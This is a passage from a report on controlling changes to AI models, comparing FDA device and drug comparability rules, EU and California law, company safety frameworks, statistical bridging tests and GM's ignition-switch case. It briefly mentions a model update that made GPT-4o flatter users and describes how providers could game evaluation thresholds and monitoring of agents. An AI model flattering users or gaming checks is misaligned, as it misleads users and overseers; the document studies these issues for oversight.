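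The FDA's rule is that manufacturers must re-establish validation after any software change, so even the smallest change needs some evidence, but the amount varies. The FDA tells manufacturers to begin with a regression analysis, in which engineers use the specifications, source code and test plans to work out which parts of the program the change could affect. They then rerun tests that those parts passed before and compare the results. Good records of how the parts connect can reduce this work. For instance, if the alarm code exchanges data only with the module that calculates heart rate, the company can concentrate on those two parts. The FDA warns that failing to archive old tests can make revalidation much more expensive.

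The same FDA guidance calls for tighter control of software than of hardware, because a seemingly trivial edit can cause serious problems elsewhere in the program. It warns that managers may think the opposite because software is so easy to change. An AI company can edit a system prompt even more easily than a device maker can rewrite code.

A device maker has to revalidate after every change but needs the FDA's permission for only some. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the rules. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices that need full premarket approval,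 where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplementary application. The maker documents other changes in its files and, for devices with premarket approval, reports them to the FDA periodically.

A series of minor changes can add up to a major one. Suppose the heart monitor's maker treats any change as minor if it lowers the share of dangerous rhythms detected by less than one percentage point. Twenty changes that each lower detection by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total, and none would need approval. The maker can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last approved version instead of the one just before it.

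### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer can often foresee changes to a device that uses machine learning. For example, the maker of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs may want to retrain it whenever clinics supply more images. Under the ordinary rules, each retrained version could need a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress let the agency authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

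The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts, as the December 2024 version did. The description of modifications specifies the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release them. The impact assessment evaluates their benefits and risks.

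The protocol is the main part of the plan. In the 2024 version, it covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, and it includes acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates.

Suppose the skin-cancer plan allows retraining on new images if the new version finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed test set (an invented threshold). The maker can release a retrained version that finds 94% without a new submission, but the plan does not cover one that finds 90%. The advantage is that the maker has to commit to a standard before it sees the result.

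Regulators also limit what a plan can cover. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for such plans. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that changes must stay within the software's original intended use, and that a maker who revises an authorised plan will probably need a new authorisation. Without that second condition, a company could get a narrow plan approved and then widen it. The forum also acknowledges that the plans make the first review more complex. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA's current guidance covers when a change still needs a new submission.

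American law also guards against the gradual drift in the heart monitor example. If another company wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan, so a chain of planned updates can't lower the standard for later devices.

So far, few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised plan. Of those plans, 72% reported a list of modifications, a protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment. The researchers call low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Low use may be due to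 timing, since the FDA finalised its first guidance on plans for AI devices only in December 2024, or many makers may not know which changes they will want to make. The figures don't show which explanation is right or whether devices with plans are safer.

The skin-cancer plan works because the software has one intended use and a biopsy can show whether its answer was right. A general-purpose language model has neither advantage. Requiring it to stay within its intended use excludes very little, and a developer often learns what post-training has to fix only after users complain. Such a plan suits a customer's product better. The pharmacy chain from the previous section could plan to update its assistant's prompt every month, provided the new version places no more wrong orders than the old one in a fixed set of simulated requests.

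A model developer could also use a plan for routine updates. For instance, it could commit to releasing a monthly update to refusal training only if the updated model refuses at least as many harmful requests as the approved version and no more harmless ones. This commitment would cover only the behaviour the developer chose to test.

### Legal definitions of a substantial change

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. If a system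 continues to learn while in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

This is much like the FDA's plan, but in the American system an outside agency reviews the plan, while under the Act the provider does the assessment itself for most of the uses listed as high-risk. The provider must also decide whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and for an AI system it may not be able to tell without repeating some of the tests that a new assessment would require.

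General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually takes far less.

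Computing power is easier to measure than changes in behaviour, but it predicts them poorly. For example, the instructions that xAI added to Grok in July 2025 changed its behaviour without any training.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to demonstrate compliance, would cover some configuration changes that the compute threshold leaves out. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must update their report on a model if a material change undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Such changes can include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Each developer still has to judge what is material, and Abraham and Bucknall object that current rules rely on words like "material" and "substantial" without linking them to clear thresholds for behaviour.

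Under California's SB 53, a developer of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define that phrase. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their definitions vague, since a court could more easily hold them to a precise one.

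### Company rules for testing a changed model

Companies' own frameworks have used several triggers for a new evaluation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model improved markedly on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods). It also required one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and better ways to draw out the model's abilities had accumulated. This second trigger covers many small changes, even if no single update looks important.

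The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, if they meant that earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. It also covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A developer has to test an update to know whether this second rule applies.

These frameworks are difficult to enforce from outside. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The study assessed written commitments, so a company could act more or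 less carefully than its score suggests.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need change logs to tell reasonable revisions from unjustified weakening. A company that keeps no such log for its safety rules has skipped the last step of change control for the rules that are supposed to govern its other changes.

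They also point out that a safeguard can become less effective even if the model stays the same, because outsiders find new attacks or build better harnesses. Change control that starts only when the developer changes something would never call for a new test in response. A time limit would require one whether or not the developer had changed anything.

### Three triggers based on behaviour

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed replacing "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each leading to a different duty.

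| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
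| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing, the tools or the reasoning budget | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger requires no test, because a provider knows when it has edited a prompt. An auditor with access to the provider's records could check whether it reported the edit. The capability and drift triggers depend on measurements, so someone has to choose the test prompts and set the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall say their thresholds are illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviours matter most.

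The three triggers complement one another. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 would have set off the component trigger on the first day, and customers would have known about it. The capability trigger would have required a new evaluation only if the benchmark suite included a test that showed the 3% drop and the drop exceeded the threshold.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could game any threshold. A provider might optimise its model for the reference tests while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere, and even an honest provider may focus on what the regulator measures. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, which they say would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. But frequent changes would make it harder to compare a new version with its baseline, so a regulator would need to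 run each new test on the old version as well.

They also expect providers to resist, because the triggers would add costs and limit silent updates. Current disclosure falls well short of the proposal. Of the nine providers they studied, eight kept public release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

### Whether the effects stay local

A company can call an untested change minor only if it has good reason to think the effects will stay local. In ordinary software, that reason comes from the program's structure. If the heart monitor's screen-brightness code shares no data or resources with its alarm code, an edit to the brightness code should not affect the alarm. An engineer can often confirm this separation by reading the program, although the FDA's warning about trivial edits shows that engineers sometimes miss a connection.

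A language model has no such boundaries between tasks. The weights that help it answer a question about contract law also help it answer one about cooking. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, and nobody can currently read the new weights and list which answers will change. Some developers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on instead. This changes far fewer weights, but the add-on still affects the calculation of every answer the model gives with it.

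The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it needs new approval. In Kaya's experiments on 4-bit copies, the effect on refusals depended on the pattern of the rounding errors as well as their size, so a rule based only on size would have missed the pattern's effect.

A line in a prompt is much easier to read than a set of weights, but its effects can be just as hard to contain. The model processes the whole prompt for every request, so a line about one subject can affect answers about another. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude's messages looked like a matter of style, and a reader could reasonably have called it minor.

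An average can also hide a harmful effect. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a prompt change may improve accuracy in 90% of cases and reduce it in the other 10%. These figures are only an illustration. If accuracy rose by 2 points in the larger group and fell by 10 in the smaller one, the average would rise by 0.8 points. A developer who looked only at the average would approve the change despite the harm to the smaller group.

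Some changes affect only part of an AI product because the developer designs them that way. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for tax questions and sends only tax questions to the new version. Every other request still goes to the old weights with the old prompt, so the old test results still apply to them. Similarly, a filter that can only block answers doesn't change the wording of the answers it lets through.

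Arguments that a change has only local effects depend on the software around the model working correctly. Engineers can inspect that software in the ordinary way, but it can still fail, as it did when Claude requests were misrouted in 2025. For an agent that takes many steps, a filter that blocks one step can affect all the later ones, so the argument for locality is strongest when each request is independent of the others.

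### The cost of measuring every change

A developer that can't predict the effects of a change can still measure them. This is easier for AI than for most industrial products. Carmakers can't crash ten thousand cars after every alteration, but an AI developer can run an automated test of ten thousand questions in hours, and the result applies to every exact copy in the same configuration. Badagi and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommend running an evaluation after every change to the code, model or prompt. The developer would then not have to guess whether a change was minor before testing it.

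*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes strict change control for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models and validate them. Under the proposal, every change to an AI agent's system prompt triggers revalidation. The bank stores a hash of the approved prompt, compares it with the hash of the running prompt each time the agent acts, and suspends the agent if they differ. The bank also suspends the agent when the outside company that supplies the underlying model releases a new version, and it cannot waive retesting for agents in the two higher risk tiers.

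The hash check counts even a corrected spelling mistake as a change, so nobody has to classify changes. This requires a lot of testing. For an agent in the highest tier, the bank needs at least 500 sample runs that record the agent's reasoning, and people must review at least a tenth of them. Correcting one spelling mistake therefore means reviewing at least 50 transcripts, and the agent is out of service in the meantime. The minimum for the lowest tier is 50 runs, so the amount of testing depends on how much harm the agent could do.

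After approval, the bank continues to compare the agent's recorded reasoning with the approved sample. A small deviation leads to a human review, and a large or persistent one takes the agent offline. Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold so that about 5% of checks on an unchanged top-tier agent would give a false alarm. A bank with four such agents, each checked weekly, would have about ten false alarms a year. In their simulation, a common method of setting the threshold did much worse, flagging about 90% of the unchanged top-tier agents. The simulation used artificial data instead of a real model's output, so it shows that the statistics can work but not that the system would catch a harmful prompt.

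Five hundred runs are also too few to detect rare behaviour. If a change makes an agent do something dangerous once in a thousand runs, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 will show it.

The cost of testing a change grows with the number of behaviours to check. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% on each of 50 kinds of task. Even if it already has enough results for the old version, it needs about 2,900 attempts per kind with the new version, or 145,000 for each change. At an assumed 5 cents per attempt, each change would cost $7,250 to test. Anthropic could easily afford this for a change to its main product, but a small pharmacy chain could not afford it every month. The 50 comparisons would also produce two or three false alarms on average, which someone would have to investigate.

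Evaluations give information only about the behaviours they test and others closely related to them, so no budget is large enough to cover behaviours that nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's offline evaluations would not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, however often it ran them. Inspecting modular software can give an engineer a reason to trust parts that nobody has retested, because the change can't reach them. Evaluations can therefore replace inspection for known risks, but inspecting a well-structured program can sometimes also rule out problems that nobody thought to test for.

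A developer can't spend eight weeks testing biological capabilities after every edit to a prompt. It can run automated tests on every change and repeat the slow tests when an automated score rises sharply or a fixed period has passed, much as under Anthropic's 2024 policy. This works only if a rise in the dangerous ability would also raise the automated scores. If better tool use helped the model with laboratory planning but not with multiple-choice questions, the automated scores might not change, and the developer wouldn't repeat the slow tests until the fixed period had passed.

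## Bridging studies: carrying old test results over to a changed product

If a developer keeps training a model after eight weeks of tests, it may not have time to repeat them before launch. It can still run a short test on both versions and use the comparison to argue that the old results apply to the new version. Makers of biological medicines face the same problem when they change how they produce a drug after its clinical trials, and their regulators have written rules for comparing the old and new versions.

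### Comparing a medicine before and after a change

Biological medicines are usually large proteins made by living cells. A different tank or purification step can alter the protein, so a manufacturer can't assume that a new process makes the same drug. In 2004, regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States endorsed a common guideline on such changes through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The American edition is the FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

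Under Q5E, the manufacturer works out what the change could affect and sets criteria for a "highly similar" product. It then measures the structure, purity, biological activity and stability of the drug from both processes. The two versions may differ, but the manufacturer must know enough about the drug to predict that any differences will not make it less safe or effective. The European regulator (EMA, 2007) describes a sequence that begins with laboratory studies of quality and adds non-clinical studies (such as animal tests) and clinical studies if necessary.

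Q5E lists five possible outcomes.

| Result of the laboratory comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The products are comparable |
| Apparently highly similar, but the tests could miss a difference that matters | More laboratory tests, or non-clinical or clinical studies |
| Some differences, with good evidence that they are harmless | The products are comparable |
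| Some differences that might cause harm | Non-clinical or clinical studies, since more laboratory data would probably not settle the question |
| Large differences | The products are not comparable |

In the guideline, "bridging study" refers only to the non-clinical and clinical studies, although the laboratory comparison has the same purpose.

The routine tests that a factory runs on each batch are generally not enough to show that a changed product is comparable to the old one, because they are meant to confirm ordinary quality, not to describe the product fully. The FDA recommends measuring the same attribute by methods that work on different principles, since one method may reveal a change that another misses. A marked improvement can also make two products non-comparable. By that standard, o1-preview's test results would not carry over to the released o1 just because OpenAI considered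 it better.

The need for bridging also depends on when the manufacturer changes the process. If the change comes before the animal and human studies, there is generally nothing to bridge, because those studies will use the new product. If the change comes late and the manufacturer plans no more clinical studies, it should compare the old and new products as thoroughly as it would for a drug already on sale. AI developers often make changes at this late stage.

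### An enzyme from larger tanks

Alglucosidase alfa replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack. Without it, a stored form of sugar builds up and damages the muscles and, in babies, the heart. Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* reports that the manufacturer, Genzyme, received two approvals for the drug in 2006, both under the name Myozyme. The European product came from 2,000-litre tanks and the American one from 160-litre tanks with limited capacity.

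Genzyme then asked the FDA to approve the larger scale too. In April 2008, the company announced that the FDA had compared the biochemical characteristics of the two versions and classified them as different products (Genzyme, 2008). According to Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*, the FDA based this on differences in the carbohydrates attached to the protein. Cells use some of these carbohydrates to take up the enzyme, so a difference could plausibly affect patients. Genzyme objected that hundreds of people around the world were already taking the 2,000-litre product.

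Pink Sheet's *FDA To Genzyme* reports that the FDA demanded a second licence application. The application included a trial of 90 patients with the late-onset form of the disease, 60 on the 2,000-litre product and 30 on a placebo. In *Statistical Comments*, the FDA statistician Kammerman (2008) favoured an analysis in which treatment increased the distance patients walked in six minutes by about 28 metres relative to placebo (95% interval 2 to 54). The standard calculation gave a p-value of 0.035, but one that allowed for how the trial had assigned patients to groups gave 0.06, just above the usual limit for significance.

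The trial could show that the new product worked, but not that it worked as well as the old one. Pink Sheet reports that the FDA raised with its advisers the option of a trial directly comparing the 160-litre and 2,000-litre products.

By the time the FDA approved the drug in 2010, under the name Lumizyme, Genzyme was making it in 4,000-litre tanks. The label, reprinted in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, limited it to late-onset patients aged eight and over without an enlarged heart, so Myozyme's results in babies did not carry over. But European regulators accepted the 4,000-litre product for patients of all ages based on laboratory comparisons with the 2,000-litre one, according to EMA's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015).

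Genzyme began a study to show that the 4,000-litre product was not meaningfully worse than the 160-litre one in babies. It planned to enrol 24 patients and hoped to analyse 20. American patients would get the 160-litre product and patients elsewhere the 4,000-litre one, so a difference in hospital care between countries could have looked like a difference between the products. The study had enrolled four patients, only one of them on the 4,000-litre product, when the FDA decided in August 2014 that the two products were comparable. Genzyme stopped the study, and the EMA found that it supported no conclusion about comparability.

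According to *FDA Expands Approval of Lumizyme to treat Pompe Disease Patients*, new information had shown the products to be "chemically and biochemically comparable", so the agency expected them to be similarly safe and effective. Genzyme said in Pharmaceutical Processing World that the FDA had also reviewed clinical data. The decision was not strictly a reversal, because the 2008 comparison involved the 2,000-litre product.

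Even a completed study of babies, with ten patients in each group, would have had a good chance of ruling out only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. For a rare disease, regulators have to rely mostly on laboratory evidence, and the American and European regulators disagreed for years about whether that evidence was good enough.

### Showing that a product is not much worse

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference. Finding none proves little, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Pink Sheet reports that when another drug maker, BioMarin, argued that its data did not prove a difference between products from its clinical and commercial sites, the FDA replied that this did not show the products were the same.

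A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester fixes a margin in advance, the largest drop it would accept, and assumes that the true drop is at least that large until the data rule it out. Suppose an AI developer wants to show that a new version of a model passes at most 5 percentage points fewer tasks than the old one. Let *d* be the new pass rate minus the old one, and SE the standard error of *d*. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the new version passes the test if

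d − 1.645 × SE > −5 points

The test also has to be large enough for a good new version to pass it. Suppose both versions truly pass a share *p* of tasks, and the developer wants a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin δ. The number of tasks for each version is then

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

The first number sets the 5% error rate and the second sets the 90% chance. The square of their sum is about 8.564. If the pass rate is near 50%, 2p(1 − p) is 0.5. A margin of 5 points then requires 8.564 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,713 tasks per version, and a margin of 3 points requires about 4,758. With 1,713 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 1.7 points, so with the 5-point margin the new version passes if its score is no more than about 2.2 points below the old one's.

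These figures assume that each version gets a separate set of tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree add noise to the comparison, and the share of such tasks replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the comparison requires 8.564 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 343 tasks.

| Margin | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | Same tasks, 20% disagreement |
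|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,713 | 343 | 686 |
| 3 points | 4,758 | 952 | 1,904 |
| 1 point | 42,820 | 8,564 | 17,128 |

The calculation assumes that the versions are truly equal. If the new one is 1 point worse, its chance of passing with a 5-point margin falls from 90% to about 76%, even though a 1-point drop is within the margin. The calculation also assumes one attempt per task, one planned test and independent tasks.

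The planned test matters because a developer can keep producing candidates until one passes. A version that is truly 5 points worse has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who tried ten such versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. But requiring a good version to pass five separate tests, each with a 90% chance, leaves it only a 59% chance of passing them all if the results are independent.

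Test questions are often variations on a few templates. If 1,713 tasks came from 25 templates, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.05, the tasks would provide about as much information as 390 independent ones.

### A bridge between two versions of a model

For AI, the developer would run a fixed battery of automated tasks on the tested checkpoint and on the release, with the same harness and settings. If the release passed, the developer would apply the checkpoint's slow-test results to it. Otherwise, the developer would repeat the slow tests on the release. The developer would have to choose the battery, the margin and this rule before seeing any results.

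AI developers have some advantages over drug makers in bridging studies. The old checkpoint doesn't degrade in storage, and it can be copied exactly. Developers can test both versions on the same task, whereas a baby with Pompe disease can start treatment with only one version of a drug. They can also run thousands of tasks, while Genzyme hoped for 20 patients.

For refusals, the developer needs to show that the release does not refuse many fewer harmful requests than the tested version. For a dangerous ability, it needs to show that the release is not much better, and the calculation is the same with the sign reversed. If changes in both directions matter, it has to rule out both. With separate tasks for each version and a 5-point margin, that raises the number of tasks per version from 1,713 to about 2,165.

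Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish a badly rewritten note from an unauthorised action. They recommend retesting behaviour after each update and setting a separate limit on severe failures, so that better results elsewhere can't compensate for them. In a bridging study, this would mean a separate, much smaller margin for severe failures.

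Published AI tests that use a margin in this way are hard to find. The closest examples are release gates, which determine whether a newly trained version may replace the current one. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a working gate in enough detail to show how it performed. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a broader problem with relying on separate pieces of evidence.

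Schröder trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print. In each round the model wrote new programs, an interpreter supplied the correct outputs, and Schröder trained a new version on the programs the model had got wrong at least once. The gate used 400 tasks to look for improvement and a retention set of 300 tasks to check whether the model had lost old abilities.

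The gate accepted every version with a net gain on the 400 tasks, however small, and did not stop any of the 12 candidates in the main experiment. Such a rule would accept about half of all candidates that were no better than the current model. One candidate passed 25 tasks that its predecessor had failed and failed 19 that its predecessor had passed, a result that chance could easily produce. On a larger exam, the same candidate gained 99 tasks and lost 55, so the gate had too few tasks to measure a real improvement.

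A retention set of 300 tasks has similar limits. If the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks, the margin must be at least 5.3 points for an equally good new version to have a 90% chance of passing. If they get different results on 20%, the margin must be about 7.6 points.

When Schröder retrained models on the same data with a different random seed, each new model disagreed with its original on 90 to 144 of 2,340 tasks, or about 4% to 6%, although their average accuracy was similar. Such retraining is the closest AI equivalent of making the same drug in a new tank. Models from successive rounds, with more training data, disagreed on about 10% to 17% of another exam's tasks. None of these models passed more than about 27% of the tasks, which leaves less room for disagreement than a 50% pass rate does. Models that pass closer to half the tasks could therefore disagree more often,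 and a developer who planned for 10% disagreement could end up with too few tasks.

Part of the disagreement can also come from chance. Schröder compared the original model with itself before the main experiment and found no differences, because the software always picked the most probable token on a fixed set-up. A developer using an ordinary service could measure this noise by running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

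The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison. Schröder's first exam contained only tasks that the original model had failed when he selected them, so a new version could hardly score lower. First-round models appeared to improve greatly, but they gained almost nothing on a new exam chosen without regard to the original's answers. In the same way, a test made up only of dangerous tasks that a checkpoint failed would exaggerate the release's gains, and one made up only of tasks that the checkpoint passed would exaggerate the release's losses. A test on which both versions score near 0% or 100% can't show much of a difference.

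Shared templates also made improvements look more certain than they were. In the third round, all four of Schröder's models beat their predecessors in an analysis that treated 889 tasks as independent. But the tasks came from only 25 templates, and when he allowed for that, only one of the four improvements had a 95% interval entirely above zero.

A developer also has to give both versions exactly the same test. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed a laboratory-knowledge benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report, to make it harder and more realistic. Scores on the new questions can't be compared with scores on the old ones. A bridging study would also replace the verbal estimate their standard accepts with a number and an interval, which the standard already requires for test results.

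### Behaviour too rare to measure

Suppose the release takes no harmful action in 1,000 trials. If its true rate were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trials therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a service handling a million similar requests a day could still take up to about 3,000 harmful actions in that time.

Comparing the two versions doesn't solve this. If the checkpoint misbehaved once in a million trials and the release once in 2,000, a 500-fold increase, there would still be a 61% chance that neither would fail in 1,000 trials of each. To show that a rate of one in 1,000 had not doubled, the developer would need about 17,000 trials per version, and for a rate of one in a million, about 17 million. Giving both versions the same prompts would help little, because rare random failures seldom occur on the same prompt in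 both.

These limits are also valid only if the trials resemble real use. A thousand trials made up of ten prompts repeated 100 times each measure only how the model responds to those ten prompts.

Drug makers deal with a similar difficulty by storing the old and new products under harsh conditions, which can reveal differences in how they break down much sooner. An AI developer can use prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, as Kaya did by supplying the opening words of a harmful reply. If the provoked rate is 20% for both versions, a few thousand trials are enough to rule out a change of several percentage points. But equal rates under provocation do not guarantee equal rates in ordinary use, so the developer would need evidence that the provoked rate rises and falls with the ordinary one.

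### When the battery stands for something else

A bridging study compares versions of a model on a battery of tests, while the slow tests measure something else, such as whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Inferring equal danger from equal scores on the battery therefore requires a further step. Reynolds calls this a problem of composition, because two well-supported claims support a third only if the first supplies what the second requires. The object, population, conditions, outcome and period must all match, or the argument needs separate evidence to connect the two claims. Reynolds' example is legal research software that vendors advertised as free of invented answers because of how they had built it. A preregistered evaluation found invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

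OpenAI similarly relied on how it had built the model to argue that the earlier o1 results applied to the release. Running the same battery of tests on both versions would improve on that argument by comparing them directly, but evaluators would still have to infer from the results how dangerous the release is.

A release can be more dangerous than the tested checkpoint even when their average scores are the same. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and the battery tests each one equally often. The checkpoint succeeds at four of the steps 90% of the time but at the fifth only 10% of the time. After more training, the release succeeds at the first four 80% of the time and at the fifth 50% of the time. Both versions average 74%, so the release would pass any test based on the average. But if the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole project rises from 6.6% to 20.5%.

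This reshuffling happens in practice. In Schröder's third round, the new models failed 14% to 30% of the tasks that their predecessors had passed, even though their total scores rose. The developer could set a separate margin for each step, but each step would then need its own sample. Five steps at 343 tasks each would take 1,715 tasks, and more if the versions disagreed more often.

A change can also add an ability that the old tests never covered. If a release can handle images and the tested checkpoint could not, text questions can't measure whether images make the model more useful for harm. Image questions can't compare the two versions either, because the checkpoint can't process images. Q5E covers a similar case, in which a new process introduces an impurity that the existing tests can't measure. The FDA advises the manufacturer to develop new tests when it expects the process change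 to have specific effects, and to identify new impurities where possible.

AI developers can do this for a planned feature such as image input, but they may have no warning of an ability that emerges from general post-training. A bridging study can show that known behaviours are roughly unchanged, but finding an unexpected one requires open-ended testing of the release itself. Even a test meant only to detect a change, without judging whether it matters, needs prompts on which the difference appears.

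### What drug makers know that AI developers don't

The laboratory stage of a drug comparison depends on knowing how measured properties relate to the drug's effect on patients. Under Q5E, manufacturers consider how the drug works, how its effect varies with the dose and what earlier trials showed about side effects. If small changes in dose affect patients greatly, even a minor change in how strongly the protein binds to its target may matter. When manufacturers lack this knowledge and the products differ, the FDA suggests adding non-clinical or clinical studies.

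This knowledge can be incomplete even for a well-studied protein, as the alglucosidase alfa case shows. Regulators knew that the carbohydrates differed, but disagreed about whether laboratory evidence was enough to approve the drug for babies. They did have a mechanism to debate, a measurable clinical outcome, and years of records from patients taking the different versions.

AI developers can measure far more than drug makers, but they know less about what the measurements mean. Nobody has an established way to convert a 2-point gain on a set of virology questions into a change in the chance that a novice could make a weapon. A drug maker can eventually compare its laboratory results with what happens to patients. AI developers can't safely observe the outcome they care about, and even the slow test is only a substitute for it.

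A developer could build up some of this knowledge by running both the battery and the slow tests on pairs of past versions and checking whether changes on the battery predicted changes on the slow tests. This would give it a better basis for the allowance G, the most that later training could add to a score. The evidence would accumulate slowly. If the battery was right for ten pairs out of ten, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 clean trials. A new training method could also mean that the battery no longer predicted the slow test results, and the developer would then need new pairs before relying on it again.

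## Build identification: proving which version was tested

A bridging study compares an old version of a product with a new one, so it is useful only to someone who can tell the two apart. Manufacturers identify versions by part numbers, serial numbers and software version numbers. General Motors (GM) spent years on a safety investigation that went wrong partly because two different ignition switches had the same part number.

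### The ignition switch at General Motors

The key in a Chevrolet Cobalt turned so easily that it could slip out of the running position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and stopped the airbags from deploying in a crash. In 2014 GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

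Valukas told the US Senate that in 2006 the engineer who had originally approved GM's Cobalt ignition switch authorised a change that made the key harder to turn, but kept the old part number (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). A chronology in hearing papers of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) dates the approval of the new plunger and spring to 26 April 2006, with the note "No P/N change". The new switch went into production sometime after 26 June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that keeping the number broke GM's protocol.

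The new switch was better than the old one but had the same part number. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes an investigator who noticed that the airbag problems stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether the switch had changed. The engineer told GM in 2009 that it had not. He later testified that he did not remember authorising the change, and according to Fortune (2014) he denied doing anything wrong. The accident data differed sharply between earlier and later cars, but the unchanged part number seemed to rule out the switch as the cause.

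In 2013 an outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and compared them. GM's staff did not understand that the switch had changed until then, and the company took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. Valukas concluded that GM's investigators would very probably have finished much sooner if they had known about the change.

GM had people who could have understood the significance of the change. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee on changes to cars in production, whose members came from across the vehicle's systems so that they could recognise when an issue affected other functions. But they couldn't consider the effects of a change they didn't know about.

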